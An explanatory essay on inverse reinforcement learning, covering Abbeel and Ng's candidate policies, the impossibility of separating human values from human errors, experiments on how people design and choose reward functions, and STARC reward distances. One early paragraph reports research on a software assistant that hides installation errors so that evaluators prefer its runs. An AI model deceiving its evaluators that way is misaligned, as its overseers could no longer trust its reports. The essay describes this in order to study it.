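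But this ability is limited. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, from broader ones, such as designing a city, running a company or setting policy. In narrow tasks, people act more or less rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Broader tasks have consequences far beyond the task itself, and a designer who watches a sample of the behaviour sees few of them. Designers are also recognising good behaviour, not good rewards, as illustrated by the weights that seemed sensible to the people who chose them.

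A designer can only judge what she sees. A simulator helps, because she can replay a run, slow it down, or place the car in whatever traffic she likes, but rare events are still hard to observe. The selected nice policy has a collision figure of 0.0001, and the driver's is zero. At ten time steps per second, 0.0001 is roughly one step in collision for every 17 minutes of driving, so a two-minute test would usually show none. At that rate, she would have to watch for nearly four and a half hours to expect one such step from each of 16 candidates.

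Some events leave no visible trace. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation, so an evaluator who takes a clean log as a sign of success prefers the run with the hidden error. They prove that training on such judgements can produce policies that look better than they are, policies that sacrifice real performance to look good, or both. Abbeel and Ng's loop does not train its candidates on the designer's approval, so it does not push them to look good, although a designer can still pick one that happens to look good.

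Abbeel and Ng's guarantee compares each candidate with the expert, so it matters whether the designer wants what the expert wanted. Often she does, because she gave the demonstration herself or instructed the person who did. If she does not, the guarantee still holds for her own weights, but the expert may do badly by her standards. If a designer who wants a safe car receives the candidates from the nasty demonstration, she is guaranteed only a car about as safe as one that spends 12 per cent of its time in collisions. The set may happen to contain a much safer car, which she could then choose.

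The instruction also assumes that the designer's preferences are settled before she starts. For a narrow task they may be settled enough, since she can easily decide whether the nice car should hit people. But suppose one candidate swerves onto the verge to avoid a collision and another brakes late and scrapes past. She may have had no opinion about which was better until she saw them, and the opinion she forms may depend on which car she watched first. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cites survey research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

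If a designer's preferences change while she compares the candidates, it is not obvious which preferences to trust. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and presses a different button from then on. The agent might still prefer the first button and now be acting under compulsion. It might always have preferred the second and only now be free to press it. Or the switch might have changed its preferences. All three explanations fit the agent's behavior. Likewise, a designer who accepts a policy at noon that she rejected in the morning may have learned something, or may have lowered her standards because she was tired. In his *reward learning summary*, Armstrong concludes that human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and that settling them is closer to defining them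 than to discovering them. On that view, a designer's choice helps create the standard for judging the candidates, so she cannot simply look up her reward and compare them with it.

The method also assumes that there are few enough candidates for the designer to examine. With 15 features, she needs to examine at most 16 policies, and some will be so bad that she can dismiss them in seconds. This is the easiest of the assumptions to accept, at least in small problems, but it conflicts with the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. The safest way to satisfy that assumption is to include many features. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action would let the weights express any reward. In their grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, that would be 65,536 features. The limit of one policy more than the number of features would then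 be useless, and only stopping the loop early would keep the list short.

Finally, at least one candidate has to be acceptable. The guarantee comes close to ensuring this if the expert's performance is acceptable, the true reward is linear in the features and ε is small. But the guarantee is relative to the expert, while the designer applies an absolute standard. She may need a car that never crashes, and a candidate that falls short of a careful driver by only ε might crash occasionally. If a feature is missing, she can be left with nothing usable, as in the rocket example, though she would discover this by inspecting the candidates. She would then have to change the features or the demonstrations, a step the instruction leaves out.

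### Separating what the expert wants from the expert's mistakes

A designer can improve on an imperfect expert only by judging which parts of the expert's behaviour were mistakes. The nice driver spent 13 per cent of the time in the left lane, the least preferred of the three. The demonstration doesn't show whether this was a response to traffic, a lapse of attention, or a sign that the driver minded the left lane less than the description suggests.

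Christiano argues that this problem remains even with unlimited data. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would let a machine imitate them exactly, but to do better the machine needs a model of the person's errors, because that determines which behaviour to keep and which to discard. The error models in use are crude. In one, for example, the person chooses at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano doubts that an accurate description of human error would be any easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour.

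Mindermann and Armstrong state this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting policy is p(R). An observer can at best know the policy, and has to infer both p and R from it.

No observer can infer a reward from behavior without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Three such explanations fit the nice driver's behavior perfectly. In the first, the driver has no preferences and simply drives that way. In the second, the driver is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for taking exactly the action taken at each moment, and 0 for any other action. In the third, the driver wants the opposite, such as to crash, but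 drives carefully because they always choose the worst available action by that standard.

This is worse than the ambiguity Amin and Singh describe, which an observer can reduce by watching the expert in more environments. Here the policy already covers every situation, so further observation adds no information. The possible loss is also large, since for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the greatest possible.

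Mindermann and Armstrong spend most of the paper arguing that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward computes the policy, so no pair of planner and reward that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd explanations above, so those are about as simple as an explanation can be. And for any sensible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) needs only two more minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

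The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the odd ones. It has to include how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, although people from different cultures disagree about this and the same person sometimes judges it differently on different occasions. Mindermann and Armstrong offer qualitative support for this conjecture, not a proof.

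The formal result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer has a one-character name. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post on the subject, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that other preferences for simplicity would fail. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) extends the result to measures that also count running time. The appendix also discusses requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three explanations above, but other explanations could divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

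A reader of Armstrong's post made a more practical objection, accepting that some extra assumption is necessary but arguing that plenty of obvious ones are available. For example, if someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can reject the theory that he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to isolate the right reward, he argued, would amount to writing it by hand. They did not settle the matter. For a task like the five driving styles, the objector seems to be right, because a few obvious judgements about collisions and lanes rule out most of the wrong candidates. Armstrong's reply is stronger for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the judgements needed.

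### How much the designer's choice adds

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observation must be supplemented with a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, and so must share such assumptions.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for policies holds whether the driver wanted to avoid collisions or to cause them. But which candidate is good may depend on what the driver wanted, and somebody has to decide which it was. A designer makes that decision when she rejects the car that seeks out collisions and keeps the one that avoids them. If she also shares the driver's aims, her choice rules out the possibility that the careful driver wanted to crash, which no amount of driving could have ruled out.

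But her choice is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well. A designer who wanted crashes and always chose the wrong car would make the same choice. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* describes a similar case, in which someone receives either a sword or a phone at random and says they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the phone. If we assume that such statements are true, we learn that the person prefers the sword. We still cannot exclude a hopelessly irrational person who prefers the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails. A companion post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, argues more generally that using other people's judgements to check for bias only replaces one set of human answers with another. It also counts the researcher's decision about which method performs better as a human answer.

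At some point, therefore, the builder of the system has to trust the designer's choice. According to *Normative assumptions*, an assumption like this is part of the definition of the reward, not evidence about it, and should be judged by whether it makes a good definition. The post describes expressions of regret as useful but dependent on context, since someone thanking a formal relative for a present may not mean what they say. A designer's approval also depends on context. A choice made in front of a client, or an hour before a deadline, is a worse definition of good driving than one made at leisure.

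The choice also carries little information. Picking one of 16 candidates adds at most 4 bits to what the demonstration provides. Even a crude description of the reward, with each of the 15 features marked as good, bad or neutral, has more than 14 million possible values, though the demonstration excludes many of them. Four bits may be enough to decide whether collisions are bad, but they are far too few to fix the relative importance of lanes, distances and the verge. The choice also cannot separate two sets of weights that produce the same driving.

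A designer could examine the weights as well as the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives an example in which looking inside an agent helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Her action is the same either way, but someone reading the program that produced it could see which cards she thought Bob had and what she hoped would happen, provided that the names in the program mean what they appear to mean.

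Abbeel and Ng's weights meet that naming test, since the designer knows exactly what "right lane" refers to. But the weights are not the program that produced the demonstration, and the −0.51 for the right lane reflects only where the earlier policies had been driving.

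## How well people choose reward functions in experiments

Abbeel and Ng leave it to the designer to look through the output of an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm and choose one candidate. No published experiment appears to test this step, though several come close. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people gave an agent demonstrations and then rated from 1 to 5 how well its learned policy matched what they had intended, but they saw only one policy per round. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), people watched a robot act on rewards from two learning methods, one of them inverse reinforcement learning, so they compared methods rather than one algorithm's candidates. The algorithm in *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020)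 returns a different set of reward functions each time it runs, which is close to what a designer would face, but the researchers narrowed each set with a rule based on feature expectations instead of having a person inspect it.

The evidence therefore comes from people who write, tune or compare reward functions, and from a few experiments in which people compare behaviour.

### Writing a reward from scratch

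Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design reward functions. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty. The makers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus.

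Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls blocking some of the routes. The agent is hungry at every step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

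A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the task score itself, which pays 1 for every step without hunger, and the rewards that two participants submitted:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
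| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward. They called the reward valid in a given layout if that policy scored as well on the real task as the best possible policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid (83 per cent). With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 were (47 per cent), although the instructions asked for a reward that would work in every layout.

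Some participants may never have seen a hard layout, one that uses opposite corners. The software drew new positions for every new agent, and a third of the possible placements are hard. Each participant had to train at least three agents, and someone who trained exactly three had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing a hard layout. That could explain some of the 16 failures among the 30 participants, but probably not all of them. The first 12 participants also had a larger grid, which Booth and colleagues shrank after seeing them struggle. In the hard layout, 4 of those 12 submitted a valid reward, compared with 10 of the 18 who used the smaller grid.

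The participants also tended not to submit their best attempt. They tried about four rewards each on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had already tried another that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. A reward clearly beat another if it gave 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, which is four more per episode. One participant, P20, tried a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode under one of the algorithms, then submitted one that gave about 0.2.

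This test is rather strict. A discarded reward could win under any of three algorithms, and Booth and colleagues ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. A participant could therefore have kept the best reward for their own set-up and still have failed.

But the same study shows why a reward that suits only one set-up is a problem. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Agents trained on the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger over training with the higher discount factor and about 94,300 with the lower one. Someone who trains an agent on a reward and watches the result is therefore testing the reward and the learning set-up together. Abbeel and Ng's designer thus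 has another reason to keep the policy she inspected and not just its reward weights, which may work badly with a different solver.

### Judging states one at a time

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty should get the highest reward, that being both is worst, and that relieving thirst matters more than relieving hunger. This is a sensible ranking of the agent's states, but under the resulting reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

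P25's reasoning leaves out that rewards accumulate. In the hardest layout on the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it went to the food instead, it would earn 1 per step while eating, 0.7 more than by drinking, until it became thirsty. It would then walk nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, for a total of about −9, whereas drinking would have earned 2.7 over those nine steps. The agent would need about 17 steps of eating to make up the difference, but thirst arrives after ten steps on average, and the walk to the food takes up most of those.

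In their comments during the session, 25 of the 30 participants weighed up states in this way, and only about 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. One participant, P23, recognised the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, and that a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty made this worse. P23 still submitted a reward with both features, and it fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

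Participants could have avoided this risk by using the task score as the reward, since it is valid and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of them added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. When Booth and colleagues later compared 107 of the participants' rewards under four algorithms, the task score alone performed best with two of the algorithms.

A designer who reads a candidate's weights can easily fall into P25's trap. A designer who watches the policy is less likely to, because she doesn't have to add anything up and can easily spot an agent that never leaves the water. But she has to run the policy in a layout where the agent behaves that way.

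### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a number that does the adding up for the designer. A person ranks some runs of the agent from best to worst, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far a reward function agrees with that ranking. (A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.) For each pair of runs the person has compared, the reward function also implies an order, because one run collects more discounted reward than the other. If P pairs come out in the same order and Q in the opposite order, the coefficient is

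(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward and Y those that are tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties this is just (P − Q)/(P + Q). A coefficient of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

In their example, a self-driving car's reward function gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks the safe trip first, then the gamble, then staying parked, then the crash. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

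The three original totals look reasonable, and the error appears only when someone calculates the value of the gamble. The penalty for a crash would have to be more than 90 to make the car stay parked.

The coefficient also does not change under two of the changes that make rewards hard to read. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks that continue indefinitely, it stays the same after a positive change of units, and after potential shaping if the compared runs have the same distribution of starting states. The misleading bonus for entering the yard in the cart example would therefore not affect it.

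### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, all of whom had done research in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty again. Participants learned the rules and then reviewed 12 runs of the agent, ranked by a supposed specialist in the task. (The researchers had in fact generated the ranking from the task score.) They then saw pairs of reward functions, most of them taken or adapted from the ones Booth's participants had written, and chose the reward in each pair that better matched the specialist's preferences. Every participant worked under three conditions, with four choices in each:

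| What participants saw | Share of better rewards chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The rewards, coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better at the task. The abstract reports a 41 per cent higher success rate with the coefficient. This must be a relative increase, because the gain is 28 or 30 percentage points, depending on the condition. The rounded rates in the table would give relative increases of 43 and 46 per cent.

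When participants saw only the reward functions, 55 per cent of them did no better than the 0.5 success rate expected from guessing. This is a poor result, because in 11 of the 12 pairs the two rewards led to very different performance. Agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, and agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. The best possible average is about 96. The published list of pairs shows that choosing the reward with the lower value for being hungry but not thirsty would have been right every time. In the same 11 pairs, the worse reward makes that value positive, as P25's did.

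Three participants chose perfectly when they had only the rewards, and did so faster than with the coefficient and the plot. Six others took longer with only the rewards and chose worse. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The improvement is statistically significant even in such a small group, but the test favoured the coefficient. The specialist's ranking was based on the task score, the coefficients were based on that ranking, and the task score was then used to judge which choices were correct. Participants could succeed by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. That is fine in a tool, but a designer without a true reward would have to supply the ranking herself, and her mistakes would affect the coefficient. The comparison of completion times also leaves out the time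 needed for ranking. Ranking may take little work, at least in a world this small, where coefficients from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200.

### Tuning eight weights

Choosing between two reward functions is easier than setting the weights oneself. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, as in Abbeel and Ng's setting. One of the researchers acted as the specialist and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the total reward for both clips in each pair, so they could check whether their reward agreed with the specialist's judgments. Six of the 11 also saw the Trajectory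 Alignment Coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of test runs on average, against 20 per cent for the other group. The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. Both groups made many adjustments, with an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without.

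The landing result is much less secure than the two percentages suggest. The group without the coefficient had five members, and its average success rate was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. Since a success rate lies between 0 and 1, these figures imply, allowing for rounding, that one person's reward led to a landing nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more of the five had succeeded as often, the group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

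### Easier tasks and people without training

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave people who were not AI specialists a task much like inverse reinforcement learning. Participants watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, or a self-driving car picking up a passenger, and then had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They did this once with goals, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once with rewards, by filling in a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

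The researchers expected goals to be easier. In the main study, with 15 people and three tasks each, 47 per cent of the rewards were correct and only 18 per cent of the goals. People often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, when the robot had put it down by the end. Two follow-ups removed the difference:

| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
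|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that mark when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues conclude from the last version of the experiment that being able to score actions helped people write rewards. The percentages don't obviously support this, since people wrote correct rewards more often when they couldn't score actions, although on only one of the three tasks. Participants still preferred specifying goals to writing rewards. In the main study, writing a reward took nearly twice as long as specifying a goal, and people rated it as more work.

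A reward counted as correct if its best policy reproduced the video. Most of the correct rewards in the main study included more scores than necessary, and 9 per cent of all rewards fitted the video but also allowed other behaviour. The study did not test the rewards in a new environment.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, reading a goal or a reward and choosing which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards. Muslimani's practitioners, who had far more training, chose the better of two rewards only 65 per cent of the time without help. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Rani's tasks involve no randomness, the state consists of six or seven facts, and the robot stops when it has finished. A small reward has little opportunity to add up over 200 steps, which is where Booth's participants went wrong.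 Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that the simplicity of the tasks may hide difficulties.

### What people go by when they compare two runs

A designer who inspects policies has to judge behaviour, and people may use a different standard for that than for reward numbers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied what people go by when they compare two short stretches of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from such comparisons, which requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that they prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. An alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning that its decisions lose less compared with the best available ones.

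Suppose a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Over three moves, a vehicle that picks up two coins while driving away from the destination totals −1, while one that heads straight for the destination totals −3. The detour has the higher total reward, but the direct route has lower regret because the vehicle that took the detour now has to drive back.

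Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to judge by total reward and another ten to judge by regret, while a third ten had no such training. All thirty knew the rewards in the delivery game and judged 50 pairs of routes each. Each trained group's choices fitted the standard it had learned better than the untrained group's choices did. The researchers then gave the choices to a learning algorithm that assumed the same standard. The rewards learned from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the untrained group. The results for the group trained in total reward were comparatively poor, even though its choices fitted the algorithm's assumption better than the untrained group's did.

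In another experiment, participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged routes in a different game with different rewards. Training in total reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is laborious to calculate and participants also had to learn a new game. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people's choices in the new game already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted total reward.

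This is mildly encouraging for Abbeel and Ng's designer, who judges how well a car drives and doesn't need to add up points. But each group had only ten people. The participants were also applying a reward that the researchers had taught them, so the experiment can't show how people judge from their own preferences.

### Choosing between policies by watching them

The largest experiment, and the closest to the designer's task, is in Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). In it, 280 people recruited online chose between policies for a gridworld containing coloured balls, lava and a goal. The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each on a different set of weights for the same five features. Abbeel and Ng's candidates also differ only in the weights they give to shared features. Participants knew the weights that counted: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for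 a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step.

In each of five rounds, a participant watched the current policy and corrected any actions they disagreed with. The software then proposed whichever other trained policy agreed best with the corrections so far. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group compared them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

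The proposed policy was often worse than the old one. In the control group, only 65 per cent of the updates improved the average score over 18 test boards. When an update lowered that average, people who had compared the policies on the corrected board chose correctly 42 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. People who had seen the board where the policies differed most chose correctly 73 per cent of the time.

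People probably made these mistakes because of which board they watched, rather than because they failed to notice bad behaviour. An update can do better on the board that prompted it and worse on most others, and someone who watches only that board will reasonably accept it. When the update did improve behaviour on the corrected board, people who watched that board chose correctly for it 90 per cent of the time. They were also as satisfied with what they had seen as people who watched the more informative board, so they had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

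The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results. The reported test statistics are too large to come from comparing participants one by one, so the researchers must have counted every decision separately, as if one person's five choices were independent. The difference between 42 and 73 per cent is probably too large for this to explain away.

A bigger obstacle to using the method on Abbeel and Ng's candidates is that Solomon and colleagues used the true weights, which the designer doesn't have, to find the board where two policies' scores differ most. The designer could instead look for situations in which two candidates behave most differently, which requires no reward. But some differences in behaviour don't matter, and the experiment did not test whether people choose as well when shown situations selected this way.

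## What a wrongly chosen reward does in a new environment

A designer can choose badly among Abbeel and Ng's candidates without losing any reward at first. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). A collects only the first feature and B only the second, and both earn 0.5, the most that any policy in that environment can earn. Suppose the designer keeps B and the weights (0, 1) that produced it.

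The agent then moves to an environment that offers two other policies: D, with feature expectations (1, 0.6), and E, with (0, 0.7).

| Weights | Value of D | Value of E | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's weights (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | E |
| True weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.35 | D |

An agent that optimises B's weights picks E and earns 0.35 in true reward, when D would have earned 0.8. The regret is 0.45, although the same weights produced no regret in training. An agent that optimises A's weights, (0.71, 0.71), picks D.

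The designer cannot detect the problem by watching B, but she might detect it by calculating what the expert's behaviour is worth under each candidate's weights. Under the weights (0, 1), the expert's behaviour is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1, so an expert with these weights would have been doing half as well as possible. Under A's weights, the expert's behaviour and A are both worth 0.71. A designer who trusts her expert should therefore be suspicious of weights under which the expert does much worse than the candidate. This check is weak, because if the expert had followed B, which is also optimal under the true weights, (0, 1) would have passed and still led to E.

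### Keeping the policy or optimising the weights again

If the designer keeps the policy, an error in the reward weights does no further harm, because nothing uses them any more. But the policy's actions may no longer have the effects they had in training, or the agent may reach states in which nobody has tested it. The agent will also miss new opportunities such as D.

If the designer keeps the weights, a solver searches all the policies possible in the new environment for the one with the highest value under those weights. This lets the agent adapt, but it also favours any behaviour that the weights overrate, including behaviour that was impossible in training. The designer should inspect the new policy before using it, but in this example E would look like a slightly weaker B, and she would object only if she knew that D was possible.

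In Booth and colleagues' gridworld study, many of the participants' rewards were valid in the easy layout but not in the hard one.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing a reward's weights with those of a better one does not show whether it is bad, because very different weights can create the same incentives. In the driving experiment, for example, adding 0.1 to all five position weights does not change which policy is best, but it moves the weight vector by 0.22, four times the length of the nice driver's vector of position weights. Conversely, the weights (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are almost identical but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

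*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a family of distances called STARC metrics ("standardised reward comparison") that avoid both errors. One way to compute such a distance has three steps.

1. Fix any reference policy. Replace the reward for each action in each state with the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the reference policy than to follow the reference policy throughout. Potential shaping has no effect on these advantages, so this step removes it.
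2. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

The distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It equals the sine of half the angle between the two lists. A distance of 0.5 is large. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a companion paper by the same pair, describes rewards that far apart as roughly orthogonal, but by this formula 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, and a right angle gives 0.71.

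The distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the second reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss under the first reward, as a fraction of the gap between its best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove that, for some such replacement, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. *STARC* (2023), which introduced the metrics, therefore describes a small distance as both necessary and sufficient for the two rewards to order policies similarly. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not by itself determine the loss.

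The distance also depends on the environment. In the A, B and C example, the same idea can be applied directly to the weights. Both features matter there, and the 45-degree angle between B's weights, (0, 1), and the true weights, (0.5, 0.5), gives a distance of 0.38. In the new environment the only choice is between D and E, so the weights matter only through the value they give to the difference between the two, (1, −0.1). This difference is worth −0.1 under B's weights and 0.45 under the true weights. Dividing each number by its absolute value gives −1 and 1, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

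### What behaviour leaves open

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate analyse the three most common models. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert can take any action, with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. A maximum causal entropy expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

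For each model, they work out exactly which changes to the reward leave the expert's policy the same. The two that matter most for what follows are potential shaping, described earlier, which moves reward around in time, and redistribution, which raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another while keeping the average the same. For the two noisy experts, only these two changes and their combinations leave the policy the same. For an optimal expert, more changes do, because the reward for an action the expert rejects can fall by any amount.

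A wrongly chosen reward does little harm in the training environment. For the noisy experts, all rewards that fit the behaviour rank all policies in the same order. For an optimal expert, all rewards that fit have the same optimal policies but can rank the other policies differently. These results assume that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state and that the behavioural model is exactly right.

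The trouble starts when something changes:

| Change to the reward | Safe if the dynamics change? | Safe if the discount factor changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | No |
| Redistribution between outcomes | No | Yes |
| Lower reward for rejected actions | No | No |

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem about changes in dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. Suppose a behavioural model gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by redistribution under dynamics τ₁, and let τ₂ be any different dynamics. Then every set of rewards that produce the same policy under τ₁ has a diameter of 1 under τ₂, where the diameter is the largest STARC distance between two members of the set, or the limit that such distances approach. So whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour include two that rank policies in almost opposite orders in the new environment.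 An algorithm has to return a single reward, and by the triangle inequality that reward is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of the two.

Their example is a grid that wraps around at the edges, on which an agent can go up, down, left or right. In training the grid is slippery. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Consider two rewards for moves:

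| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up-right | 1 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down-right | 1 | −1 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Down-left | −1 | 1 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left | −1 | −5 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns nothing, so no amount of behaviour on that grid can distinguish the two rewards. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves as intended, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second. (Skalse and Abate print 3 and −3 where this table has 5 and −5. With their numbers, the averages under the two rewards agree only up to a factor of three.)

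The theorem holds however similar the two environments are, but this is less serious than it sounds. Suppose the training grid is slightly slippery, so that the agent slides diagonally 1 per cent of the time, equally often to each side. The same construction still works, but the second reward must now assign 399 to an accidental move up and to the right, to outweigh the −1 for moving right as intended. Hardly anyone has preferences like that. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward, so a designer who can exclude absurd rewards is in a better position.

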